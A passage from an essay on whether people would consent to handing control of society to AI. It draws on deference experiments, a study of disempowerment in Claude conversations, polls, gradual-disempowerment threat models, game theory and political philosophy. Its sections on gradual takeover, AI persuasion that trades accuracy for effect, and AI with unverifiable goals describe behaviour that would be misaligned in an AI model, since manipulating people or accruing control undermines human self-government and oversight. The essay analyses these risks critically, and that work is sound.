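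In the experiment with the time limit, 170 of the 485 participants used the chatbot once or never, and whether the chatbot was right or wrong made no significant difference to their scores. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who did well on a short intelligence test or enjoyed effortful thinking were less likely to.

Consulting an AI also seems to make people less willing to admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even though the advice was wrong and participants had a financial incentive to be accurate. The researchers chose questions that the AI would almost always get wrong, and they did not test what happens when it is usually right. Their results also suggest that whether advice replaces a person's judgement or only informs it depends partly on the stakes, which is mildly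 encouraging for large public decisions. But admitting ignorance matters a great deal on a council, because a councillor who says "I don't know" can then consult another expert.

People may continue to defer to AI even when they dislike doing so. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describes focus groups in which software engineering students said they had stopped evaluating the information and code that AI gave them. When two of them got stuck, they asked AI for more help instead of trying to repair their understanding or use it differently. One recalled being unable to tell whether AI was on the right track after it changed many things at once in unfamiliar parts of a project. Students felt ashamed of relying on AI and frustrated when it was confidently wrong, and one called it a "gaslighter". The researchers thought these feelings gave the students less reason to break the habit.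 A few focus groups cannot show how common this is, but being free to close the chatbot at any time was not enough to make these students stop.

### What people ask chatbots to decide

Laboratory puzzles have right answers and low stakes, unlike many of the questions people bring to chatbots about their marriages and illnesses. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations that users had with Anthropic's Claude on its consumer site between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. To protect privacy, the team used one AI model to filter out conversations with negligible relevance, such as purely technical ones, and another to rate the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95 per cent of the second model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

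The study uses "disempowerment" to describe what happens to one person in a particular situation, rather than humanity's loss of collective influence. People are disempowered in this sense if their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions do not fit their values. Since a transcript rarely shows what a person values, Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. In severe cases, the AI might confirm a delusion, or a user might say they trust only its ethical guidance or let it make decisions in all areas of their life.

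Severe cases were rare. Anthropic's summary of the research gives rates of roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were far more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. Signs that the potential had become real, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting sending a message that Claude had drafted, appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations for beliefs and 0.018 per cent for actions. Sharma and colleagues think these last two figures are probably too low, because people who regret taking advice may never return to say so.

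The rates varied widely by subject. About 40 per cent of the conversations concerned software development, where moderate or severe potential was below 1 per cent. It was about 8 per cent for relationships and lifestyle, and about 5 per cent each for healthcare and for society and culture. In the version of the data that Anthropic charted, it was about 3 per cent for legal and government matters. People therefore left the most to Claude in areas where values matter most, which is the opposite of what a reader of Bigman and Gray might expect.

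These figures do not measure how often people defer to AI. Sharma and colleagues say that deference is not always disempowering, and that losing a skill need not be either, as when someone who can no longer navigate by the stars has GPS instead. By their definition, a user who let Claude make every decision would have lost nothing if the advice was accurate and fitted their values, even though this user resembles a willing subject of a benevolent AI more closely than anyone else in the data. The figures also count conversations, not people, and because the researchers looked at each conversation separately, they could not see whether anyone was coming to rely on Claude more from week to week.

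The descriptions of what users did tell us more about their willingness to defer. Users asked "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?" and usually accepted the reply. When Claude passed moral judgements, users had almost always asked for them and rarely disputed them. Some users sent its drafts to partners and relatives word for word. In roughly 1 conversation in 3,900, a user treated Claude as a supreme authority, sometimes addressing it as "Master", though the classifier had mistakenly included a few conversations in which the user wanted to be the master. Anthropic concluded that users were "voluntarily ceding" their agency and that Claude was not pushing them to give it up.

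Users also seem to have liked these conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average, for beliefs, values and actions. Approval fell well below average when there were signs that users had actually adopted a judgement or taken an action at odds with their values, but it stayed high when they seemed to have come to believe something false. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people's short-term preferences may conflict with their long-term interests, but allow that the ratings might also reflect "a robust human desire to defer".

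The ratings do not show which of these is right. The fall in approval is partly a result of the method, because the researchers used regret as one sign that an action had gone against someone's values. People who followed advice and were glad of it would not show up in that group. The high ratings are also ambiguous, since users rated whole conversations and nobody knows how they would have rated a more reserved reply. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. Moderate and severe cases became more common in the same sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether users had become more deferential or a different group of users had started leaving ratings.

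If users approve of being told what to do, a company that trains its model to please them may end up with a more directive model. Sharma and colleagues tested one model of the kind developers use to predict which replies people will prefer, and found that selecting replies with it didn't greatly change how many were disempowering. So this kind of training might not make the problem worse, but it can't be relied on to fix it.

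### Opinion polls and an AI minister

*European Tech Insights* (2021), a survey by IE University in Spain, asked 2,769 people in eleven countries about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to people's data. Of the Europeans, 51 per cent were in favour. Support reached 66 per cent in Spain, while 69 per cent of British respondents were against. Supporters were agreeing to give an AI seats in parliament, which is less than the final say, and their answers partly reflect how they feel about politicians.

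Later surveys also found distrust of politicians. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, runs the Global Dialogues, a series of surveys that each reach about a thousand people across dozens of countries. In 2025, respondents expressed more trust in AI chatbots than in their elected representatives or in the companies that make the chatbots, even though those companies decide how the chatbots behave. But trusting a chatbot is different from wanting it to govern, just as many people trust their doctor more than their member of parliament without wanting the doctor to govern them.

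When asked about control over AI, people tend to say they want more of it. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that about six in ten American adults wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, though nearly three-quarters said they would let it help them with everyday activities at least a little. In a Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 American adults later that year, 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is provably safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, and few respondents can have had a settled view of superintelligence. But the result fits with Pew's, and neither survey suggests much public appetite for handing over control.

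Albania is the best-known case of a government that claimed to have given an AI a ministry. The AI, Diella, began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on the state's online services portal, where it helped people obtain documents. That September, the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as the minister for public procurement and promised that it would make government tenders free of corruption. The ministries were supposed to hand over decisions on tenders to it step by step.

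Diella had much less legal authority than its title implied. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so Diella held no office and Rama answered for whatever it produced. When the government appointed Diella, it did not explain what human oversight there would be or how it would stop someone from manipulating the system. Rama and the state agency that built the software kept control of the system's aims. Albanians did not vote on the appointment, and the opposition called it unconstitutional. The episode is weak evidence about whether people will accept rule by AI, but it shows that a politician thought a machine would be a popular answer to corruption.

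### From small delegations to a permanent one

Almost all of this evidence concerns choices that people could reverse. A participant who followed the faulty chatbot lost at most 20 cents and a lottery entry, and could ignore it on the next question. Being able to go back is a reason to let someone else decide, so people who deferred in these experiments might well refuse a permanent arrangement. They were also deciding only for themselves, whereas a handover would bind everybody, including the third or so of participants who hardly used the chatbot. These experiments therefore don't show that a majority would vote to give an AI irrevocable power, and the polls give some reason to think that it would not.

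The evidence applies more to a gradual handover. In the city with the paper veto, nobody ever faced a permanent choice. Each spring, councillors decided whether to examine a few lines of the budget, and each decision was small and easy to reverse at the time. The experiments measure fairly similar decisions. The arrangement stayed revocable because somebody kept checking, but many people in the experiments gave up checking when an AI offered a fluent answer. The remedy that worked best in the laboratory, payment combined with immediate feedback, would be difficult to reproduce in a city, because nobody tells a council on the same evening which of its eight thousand budget lines was a mistake.

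In a city, opposition parties and journalists gain from finding the council's errors, and auditors are paid to look for them. None of the experiments included anyone with a stake in proving the AI wrong, so they may exaggerate how easily an institution would defer to it. How much these checks help depends on whether the people doing them work independently. If the auditor and the journalist consult the same system as the council, they are likely to make the same mistakes with the same extra confidence.

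People who want to keep a decision can still drift into giving it up. The participants in the experiment by Owens and colleagues knew that they were choosing between themselves and a partner, and they paid to choose themselves. Somebody who accepts a chatbot's draft of an email probably does not think they are giving up a decision, because they can still edit the draft and they are the one who sends it. If being able to adjust the result slightly is enough to overcome aversion to algorithms, people could satisfy their desire for control at every step and still have very little influence over the final outcome.

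This also explains how the same people can oppose handing control to AI and still defer to it every day without being hypocrites. Pollsters ask them who should run society, but they decide whether to use a chatbot one task at a time. Someone who refuses its help has to spend more time and effort right away, and the refusal makes no noticeable difference to whether humans remain in control, just as one driver staying home makes no noticeable difference to traffic. Any loss of collective control comes later and affects everyone. Someone might therefore want strict national limits on AI and still find it sensible to have AI write their letters. So a large majority against a handover in the polls is weak evidence that a country is not drifting towards one.

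## What would make a handover willing

A country that drifts into a handover has not obviously agreed to one. Each person may have acted freely at every step, yet most of them might have refused the result if asked. Whether such a handover is willing depends on what valid consent requires. Medical ethics gives a fairly detailed answer, because surgeons need permission to do things that would otherwise be assault. A patient's signature counts only if she understands what the operation involves, has a real alternative and signs without undue pressure. She must also have the right to decide. She can consent for herself and, within limits, for her young child, but not for her neighbour.

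In a *New York Times* essay, which the Bulgarian site Taralej republished as *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, Ezra Klein imagines offering Americans a red button. If they press it, China becomes by far the most powerful country, so advanced that Americans can hardly follow what is happening in science or the economy. In return, they become richer than ever, with new medicines, cheap energy and machines to do their work. Americans can never get control back. Klein thinks technologists hope for a more extreme version of this future, with AI in China's place.

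The button at least makes the decision visible. Somebody states the terms, people can argue about them, and everyone knows afterwards whether anyone pressed it. Klein can easily imagine people's control and understanding of public life passing to machines bit by bit instead. If that happened, there would be no moment when anyone could check whether the conditions for consent held.

### How control could pass without a decision

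In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues describe in detail how this could happen. They observe that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people. A firm needs workers and customers, a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and an idea needs people to repeat it. This dependence is a safeguard, though nobody designed it as one, because people can withhold their help. AI that can do the same work removes the safeguard, even if no AI system ever rebels.

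In the economy, the process starts when firms find that AI does one task after another better or more cheaply than their staff. Most people get their share of what the economy produces through wages, so as firms need less labour, less of the spending comes from ordinary people, and firms have less reason to make what those people want.

Ball follows the same process inside a single company in *The Silent Consensus*, an essay he adapted from his Harvard lecture. The company's AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts, decide where to invest and run its factories. They do all this better than rival companies where people work with AI's help. Once human managers only slow the company down, they and the owners have a powerful incentive to let the AI systems manage it. If the same thing happened throughout the world economy, Ball argues, competition would drive people to give up their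 leading role in it, and markets might serve machines' demands as much as people's, or more. He does not claim to know what would happen next. Machines that valued people highly might share the wealth, or a few people might hold extraordinary power over everyone else.

This can happen while the managers keep their jobs. *machine organizations*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes an "implicit handoff" as one possible future for Anthropic. The organisation chart stays the same, and Amodei keeps his title and attends important meetings, but Claude prepares him for them and does almost all of his strategic planning and correspondence with staff. Employees approve Claude's work without seriously checking it, because they are more likely to add mistakes than to fix them.

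Culture could change in a similar way. People have always written and shared the songs, news and sermons, so an idea that quickly ruined those who held it would have trouble spreading. If AI systems write most of what people read and talk with them for hours a day, an idea could spread without doing people any good. People might also come to find it odd or irresponsible for a human to make an important decision.

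In *These Parchment Barriers*, Ball points out that rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials who were willing to serve, and taxpayers who were willing to pay. Autonomous weapons could replace the soldiers, software the officials, and taxes on data centres the taxes on wages. The state would then no longer need to bargain with society as a whole, and the public might have little influence over it. Elections could continue, but a government would have much less to fear from ignoring the results.

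Kulveit and colleagues think these changes could reinforce one another. Economic power shapes what people believe and what governments decide, and cultural changes affect how people vote and spend. People usually check an overly powerful company by electing a government that will regulate it, and they check a bad government through means such as strikes, tax revolts and a hostile press. These checks would all weaken at around the same time.

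Rivalry between countries adds to the pressure. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states compete for power because no higher authority protects them, not because they want to dominate. They consider integrating AI into command and control increasingly essential to military strength, and they count keeping meaningful human control over such systems among the "wicked" problems, which have no neat technical solution. They treat the erosion of control, in which people grow dependent on AI and leave more and more to it, as a separate danger from AI agents that escape or AI systems that rapidly improve themselves.

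All this is prediction, and critics can reasonably ask why the owners would let it happen. A company with no human managers still has shareholders, and AI systems aligned with those shareholders should warn them before they lose something they value. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz nevertheless describes gradual disempowerment as the default outcome even if developers solve alignment, because people voluntarily grant AI more and more power. A warning also helps owners only if they can act on it without being ruined.

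### Two firms that would both rather not

Suppose two competing firms must each decide whether to keep humans in charge or automate their management. The numbers below stand for everything the owners care about, including their own say in how the firm is run.

| | Rival keeps humans in charge | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps humans in charge** | 10 for each | 6 for the firm, 12 for the rival |
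| **Firm automates** | 12 for the firm, 6 for the rival | 8 for each |

If the rival keeps humans in charge, the firm gets 10 by doing the same and 12 by automating. If the rival automates, the firm gets 6 by keeping its managers and 8 by automating. Automating is therefore better by 2 whatever the rival does, and the rival can reason the same way. In this prisoner's dilemma, both automate and get 8, although both could have had 10 by keeping humans in charge.

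The loss might not show up in the accounts. Suppose that having a say in their firm is worth 4 to its owners, and that each of the two firms makes a profit of 6 when humans are in charge of both and 8 when both have automated. An economist would see profits rise by a third and might conclude that the owners got what they wanted, but by their own standards they are worse off, because they gained 2 in profit and lost a say worth 4.

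Competitive pressure probably does not invalidate each firm's decision to automate, because nobody threatened either firm. A shopkeeper who buys a card reader to keep up with the shop next door has consented to buying it, and no court would cancel the sale because trade was difficult. But the pressure does undermine the claim that the firms together chose a world without human managers. Each firm could decide only what to do itself, given what it expected the other to do, and both would have signed a binding agreement to keep humans in charge if someone had offered one.

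A law could give them that agreement. If the state fined any firm 3 for automating its management, automating alone would be worth 9 instead of 12, and automating alongside the rival would be worth 5 instead of 8. Keeping humans in charge would then be better whatever the rival did. Any fine above 2 has this effect, and the firms would never have to pay it. The firms might not need a law if they expect to compete for many years. Suppose each promises to keep its managers for as long as the other does, and to automate for good if the other cheats. A firm that cheats gains 2 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year, so cheating is worthwhile only if the firm values each year less than half as much as the year before.

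This kind of agreement is fragile. It fails if the cheat can drive its rival out of business in the first year, because the cheat then faces no losses in later years. A third firm that never made the promise can also enter the market. The firms must also be able to detect cheating, and the kind of implicit handoff that *machine organizations* describes would be very hard to detect. An inspector could confirm that a firm employs forty managers but could not easily tell whether any of them had disagreed with the software that year.

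That may be one reason proposals for the AI industry tend to focus on how capable the models are rather than who makes the decisions. In its statement on keeping people in control, OpenAI called for shared safety standards that would not put more cautious companies at a disadvantage, and said that pausing work on its most capable models in September 2026 had come at "a real competitive cost". It suggested basing the standards partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and decided to publish its own figures. As one would expect of a firm in its position, OpenAI has an interest in rules that also slow its competitors. According to Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*, Teslo told a reporter that some people in the industry want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own.

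The competitors may also be wrong about the payoffs. *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, reports that in September 2026 Ball asked whether he should be jealous that another country will be faster to build machines that it cannot control either. If he is right that this is nothing to envy, automating alone might be worth 9 instead of 12. Each side would then do best to keep humans in charge if its rival did the same, even without a fine. But each would still automate if it expected the other to, because it would get 8 instead of 6, so they would have to trust each other or be able to check what the other was doing.

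Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that voluntary pauses can end the competition between states. They expect threats to change states' incentives instead, because any state that sought dominance through AI would risk rivals sabotaging its data centres. Ball prefers agreements between government and industry, with incentives for the companies, because he fears that direct regulation would drive development underground. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* objects that this would leave a few companies with a monopoly and pay them public money to behave. The worry is fair, because people gain little by keeping control from AI systems if three or four firms end up with it.

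Whether these remedies are available also affects what counts as consent. If a society cannot restrain its firms, it does not choose a handover that comes about through competition. But a society that could pass the law, and understands what will happen without it, comes much closer to choosing the handover when it does nothing.

### Consent by using the bus

People who never vote for a handover might still seem to accept it by using what the AI provides. John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that even someone travelling on a country's roads tacitly consents to obey its laws while there. On that reasoning, residents who ride the buses in an AI-run city would tacitly consent to being governed by the AI.

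David Hume argued in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day has no real choice about leaving his country. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep. The man does not consent to the captain's authority by staying on board, because he can leave only by jumping into the ocean and drowning. Someone who can get a job interview, a mortgage or a hospital bed only by dealing with AI systems is in much the same position, so their use of these systems is very weak evidence that they accept them.

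However, consent can be valid even when the alternative is terrible. A patient with gangrene can validly consent to an amputation because she would otherwise die. The lab employee who told Teslo that rule by a benevolent AI was much better than everyone dying might say that humanity is in the same situation. But the surgeon did not give the patient gangrene. If AI companies create the danger and then offer an aligned AI as the only protection, they are more like a garage that scatters nails on the road outside. A company could answer that its rivals would have created the danger anyway. That may be true, but it is another case of the two-firm problem and not a reason to think that people agreed to be put in danger.

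Every plan Mowshowitz knows of for avoiding a handover is at least as bad as a handover, except not building superintelligent AI. If he is right, a vote on which AI should govern, or on what values it should have, would leave out the most important alternative.

### Understanding, and who shapes it

Requiring people to understand how the AI works would make consent to a handover impossible. Patients can consent to treatment without knowing any pharmacology, but they must know what the treatment is for, what could go wrong and whether the doctors can reverse it. By the same standard, voters would have to know which decisions the AI would take over, who could change its aims, and whether people could take power back in practice. These questions are fairly simple, but today's developers could not answer all of them with confidence.

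A greater difficulty is that voters might learn the answers from the system that would receive the power. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint, reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. People might resist more when asked to give up self-government than when asked to give to charity, because more is at stake. But champion debaters are about as good at arguing as people get, so a referendum campaign with AI on one side and unaided humans on the other would be unequal.

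Good reasons can persuade people without manipulating them. Manipulation gets around a person's judgement or exploits its weaknesses. One rough test is whether people would still hold their new opinion after learning exactly how they came to hold it. Some evidence suggests that AI persuasion could fail this test. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Voters won over by false claims would not have understood what they were agreeing to, even if they felt well informed.

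If someone makes a large gift to their solicitor or spiritual adviser, an English court will presume undue influence. The recipient then has to prove otherwise, usually by showing that the giver had independent advice. The court does not need to find that the adviser lied, because the relationship and the size of the gift are suspicious enough. Handing control to AI systems that advise us would be a larger gift than any of these. Under the same rule, those who wanted the handover would have to prove that it was free of undue influence, and humans would need advice from people or systems with no stake in the result.

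People can also change what they want without anybody influencing them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster calls a preference adaptive if a person comes to hold it, without noticing, because the alternatives are out of reach. His example is the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes are sour because he cannot reach them. The fox's preference is suspect because he did not form it by considering the grapes themselves. Elster distinguishes adaptive preferences from those that somebody else produces through manipulation, and from those that a person forms deliberately, as a Stoic does when he trains himself to want only what he can have.

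Suppose that in the city without a veto, a survey after thirty years finds that 90 per cent of residents are glad nobody has to sit on a council any more. They may be right, or they may have stopped wanting control because they could not have it. Elster's account suggests an experiment that might distinguish the two. Preferences that people form by trying both options tend to last, whereas purely adaptive preferences tend to reverse when the missing option becomes available. The city could give a few districts real control over their own budgets for several years and then ask again. If residents of those districts chose to give the job back to the AI, their approval would be much stronger evidence that they were willing.

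Preferences that people form by adapting to their circumstances still have value. People who lose the use of their legs often come to value their lives about as much as they did before, and it would be insulting to tell them they are mistaken. But because people adapt, their later contentment is weaker evidence that the original handover was acceptable. Adaptation may also affect people who build AI, because someone who has thought for ten years that machines will inevitably take over has a strong incentive to start finding the prospect attractive.

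### Who could agree on everyone's behalf

A person who lets an AI manage her savings is giving it control of something she owns. A handover would also bind the people who voted against it, and it is not clear that anyone has the authority to do that. A majority can normally bind a minority, for instance when it raises taxes, but this is tolerable partly because the losers may win next time. If 60 per cent of voters approve a permanent handover, and ten years later 60 per cent want to reverse it, the earlier majority prevails only because it voted first.

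Locke held that the people lend a legislature its power to make laws, so the legislature cannot pass that power on to anyone else. On his view, a parliament could take an AI's advice on every bill, but it could not vote to let the AI legislate in its place without the people's consent.

Even if everyone alive agreed, they might not have the right to decide for later generations. Thomas Jefferson argued in a letter to James Madison in September 1789 that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but may not exhaust it or leave it burdened for the next. Using mortality tables, he calculated that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in a little under nineteen years. He concluded that every constitution and law naturally expires after nineteen years, and that enforcing it longer is "an act of force, and not of right".

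Jefferson also considered the objection that a later generation can repeal a law it dislikes. He answered that a power of repeal is not the same as an expiry date, because no government is designed well enough for the majority to always get its way unobstructed. Factions capture assemblies and bribery corrupts representatives, but a law with an expiry date ends without anybody having to overcome them. His argument applies closely to the city whose veto exists only on paper.

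Madison objected in 1790 that some of what one generation does, such as fighting off a conquest, benefits its descendants so much that they can fairly inherit the debt. He also feared that if all laws lapsed at once, nobody's property would be secure as the date approached. Both points carry some weight for a handover to AI. A handover that ended famine and disease would greatly benefit later generations, and a date on which AI stopped running every hospital and power station would be dangerous. But Madison was defending laws that living people could still change, if with difficulty, so his argument gives much less support to an arrangement that nobody could ever change.

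Some critics think the industry has already failed this test, since nobody asked the public whether to build such systems. Amodei told Axios that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI. The newsletter Obsolete responded that any such process would have to begin by deciding whether to build it, and asked Amodei whether he thinks any country's public would vote for a technology designed to replace its labour. It also noted that about a thousand Americans had helped revise the document that sets out Claude's values, but that Anthropic decided what to do with their answers. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* similarly criticises AI executives who promise a flourishing democracy once superintelligence arrives but reject public input on whether it should arrive. The Intrinsic Perspective's essay *Humanity's Flight 93 Moment* (2026) urges voters and their representatives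 to take the decision away from the companies immediately.

The complaint that nobody asked the public for permission to develop AI is weaker than it seems. Nobody voted on the printing press or the car either, and a society that required a vote before each invention would have few inventions. Elected governments could have restricted AI development and mostly have not. Exame reported in September 2026 that President Trump had dismissed worries about existential risk and said that his priority was to stay ahead of China, which is a decision by an elected leader. But polls suggest that most people would refuse permission if asked, and few inventors of earlier technologies said that theirs might end human control of the world. The complaint is therefore strongest against companies that say this about their own technology.

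Obsolete grants that people might reasonably hand control to machines in areas where the machines are better at getting what everybody wants. It gives the example of robot surgeons so good that letting a human operate would be unethical. But it rejects a small group of technologists making that choice for everyone, permanently. A national vote would answer only part of this objection. Ball agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that if one country lost control of a powerful AI, the consequences would reach all the others, so American voters, even if unanimous, could not speak for people in Brazil or Kenya.

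### Giving up control for good

Even if everyone alive understood the terms, had other options and agreed, some philosophers would say that they could not validly give up control forever. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill considered whether a person should be free to sell himself into slavery. Mill generally thought that society should let adults make their own choices, even bad ones, out of respect for their liberty. But a man who sells himself gives up all his later choices, and so destroys the liberty that justified leaving him alone. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom "cannot require that he should be free not to be free", and that the law should not enforce the contract.

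The analogy with slavery is imperfect because a slave's owner controls the slave's work, movements and family, while people under a benevolent AI might have more personal agency than anyone has today. They would, however, lose collective control. Mill's argument still applies to that loss if the reason to respect a people's decision is that they should govern themselves, since a permanent handover would be their last act of self-government. It applies less well if the reason is that people usually know what is good for them, because their agreement is then evidence that the handover is good for them, even if the decision is final.

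Thomas Hobbes thought that people could give up the right to govern themselves and would be wise to do so. In *Leviathan* (1651), each person promises the others to authorise whatever the sovereign does, provided they promise the same. The sovereign promises them nothing, so it cannot break the agreement, and subjects cannot withdraw later if they dislike the result. Hobbes believed that the alternative was a war of everyone against everyone, and somebody who accepts rule by AI because it is better than everyone dying is reasoning much as he did. He also held that a promise made out of fear is binding, so competitive pressure to hand over control would not trouble him.

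Even Hobbes held that nobody can give up the right to defend their own life, and that subjects owe obedience only as long as the sovereign can protect them. His case also rests on the choice between absolute rule and chaos, but many countries have since kept the peace under governments that voters can dismiss. Anyone making a Hobbesian argument for handing control to AI would have to show that divided and revocable power could not keep people safe from it.

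Jean-Jacques Rousseau answered Hobbes in *The Social Contract* (1762). To the claim that subjects get peace in return for obedience, he replied that people also live peacefully in dungeons, and that the Greeks lived quietly in the Cyclops's cave while waiting to be eaten. He thought that a man who gave himself away for nothing would be out of his mind, and that even if he could give himself away, he could not give away his children. Rousseau also thought that a people that simply promises to obey stops being a people, because it no longer has a will of its own. He argued that a people can delegate the power to carry out its decisions, but not the will that makes them. He would therefore accept a budget system that did what the council had decided, but not one that decided what the city wanted, however good its decisions were.

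These arguments don't settle the matter, because people sometimes have good reasons to bind themselves in advance. Ulysses ordered his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and to ignore him if he begged for release. Problem gamblers ask casinos to turn them away. Some people with bipolar disorder sign instructions for their treatment during a future episode, knowing that they will object at the time. Each of these people gives up a freedom because they expect to misuse it, and a society that expected to misuse nuclear weapons or engineered viruses might want to do the same.

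When Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast, he gave up one specific freedom for one stretch of coast. He gave the orders himself, and the crew untied him once the ship was out of earshot of the Sirens. A general and permanent handover to AI would cover decisions that nobody had yet thought of, so people could not set the terms for them in advance, and nobody would be in a position to give control back.

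Some permanent commitments do seem acceptable. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish human dignity or the basic principles of democracy, and few people think that this wrongs later Germans. The ban removes an option forever, but it protects their power to decide nearly everything else. A permanent commitment is much easier to justify if it keeps later people in a position to govern themselves. A complete handover would take that power from them, but a narrow one might not. For example, people could give an AI the final say over inspections under an arms treaty for nineteen years at a time, the term Jefferson favored, and let the arrangement lapse unless they voted to renew it. Even then, few human inspectors might still know the job when the term ended.

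## Whether an AI could know better what is good

People who favour a handover expect AI systems to make better decisions than humans do. A decision can be better because it finds a better way to reach a goal or because it pursues a better goal. An AI that forecast floods more accurately than a city's engineers would give residents a better way to keep their cellars dry, which they already want. An AI that concluded that the city ought to close its slaughterhouse would be proposing a different goal. Residents can check a flood forecast against what happens, but it is hard to say what they could observe that would show whether the slaughterhouse ought to close.

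An AI that was better at predicting consequences would settle many moral disagreements. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that much apparent moral disagreement is really about facts. Two people may disagree over legalising euthanasia, for example, only because they expect different consequences. But the essay also warns that people agree on health and wealth partly because these help with almost any aim. Someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of getting what one wants will both vote for hospitals. If technology could give each of them exactly what they asked for, the first might choose unbroken bliss with hardly any wants left, which the second might think a waste of a life. An AI's aims therefore matter more as it becomes more capable.

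Suppose an AI with an excellent record in medicine, law and economics concludes that eating meat is wrong, even if the animal lived well and died without pain. Its argument runs to millions of steps and uses concepts that no human has yet mastered. Nobody can follow it or find a mistake in it. Whether people should believe the AI depends partly on what moral claims are about.

### Three views of moral claims

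Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. If it is correct, the AI may have discovered something about meat that humans had missed. In a passage that Forethought quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom speculates that the human brain is badly suited to philosophy, and that our best philosophers are like dogs walking on their hind legs. If realists are right, people have also missed moral truths before, since many once thought slavery normal. Humans may be slower to notice a wrong done to chickens, which can't argue or rebel as enslaved people could. Forethought cautions, however, that people today judge the past by values that the same history gave them, so they would probably see progress whichever way history had gone.

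Other philosophers think that values depend on human attitudes, such as what people would care about if they were well informed and had thought carefully. On this view, an AI could still correct us, because people are often wrong about what they would care about. But it would have to learn the answer by studying humans. The conclusion about meat would be true only if it followed from something in us, such as our dislike of cruelty. Intelligent crocodiles might reach the opposite conclusion without being mistaken.

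On a third view, values depend on each agent's own attitudes. If the AI reflects on its values and comes to oppose eating meat, it has learned something about itself, which doesn't by itself give the butcher a reason to change his values. The AI could still help him by working out what he would think after long reflection, though the answer might be different for another butcher.

Philosophers have long argued over these views without agreeing. Forethought suggests that anyone who finds the subject confusing can instead try to predict whether humans, AIs and aliens would all come to hold the same moral views under good conditions. Realists have the most reason to expect that they would. Someone who thinks values depend on human attitudes might expect humans to agree with one another but not with AIs, and someone who thinks values depend on each agent might expect hardly any agreement. Forethought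 considers agreement among humans alone less plausible than people commonly suppose, because shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to the same views. If so, "aligned with humanity" may not specify a single set of values for an AI to have.

### Why knowing the good might not be enough

Moral realism by itself does not make a wise AI safe to follow, because the AI might know the moral truth and not act on it. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and that skill can serve any end. One of the paper's examples is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. That AI could study moral philosophy and use it to predict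 what humans will object to, without changing its goal.

David Hume thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. This view would support Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom does not rely on it. Even if some moral beliefs can motivate action without a desire, an AI might have a stronger desire that overrides them. It might also be extremely intelligent without forming those beliefs, or work so differently from a human mind that it has nothing we would call beliefs or desires.

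Realists can reply that Bostrom's notion of intelligence leaves out part of rationality. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Even if he plans well, he seems irrational, because he has a reason to avoid agony on any day. If moral facts give reasons too, a fully rational mind would recognise those reasons and, many realists add, would want to act on them.

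Bostrom answers that Parfit's man need not be unintelligent, and that an AI could likewise plan superbly and lack whatever else full rationality requires. This answer protects the thesis but makes it fairly modest. The thesis concerns which minds are possible, and Bostrom notes that it does not cover how easy each would be to build. A system that learned from centuries of human moral argument may be much more likely to care about morality than a mind picked at random. Still, the AI's record in medicine and economics shows only that it is good at prediction and planning. Residents could not tell from that record whether the AI was wise or had a goal as arbitrary as counting grains of sand, and checking an AI's values is itself difficult.

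Humans may also fail to act on moral truths. If moral beliefs always motivate people to act, Forethought argues, people might avoid learning the truth, as some avoid a lecture on how much they ought to give to charity. If moral beliefs don't always motivate, people might accept the truth without changing what they do, like many who already think they should give more. A moral realist could see this as a reason to hand over control, since an AI might do what people know is right but won't do themselves. But Forethought expects the correct moral view, if there is one, to strike most people as very weird or even alien. Residents might then be as horrified by an AI that had found the truth as by one that had gone badly wrong.

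### What people would want if they were wiser

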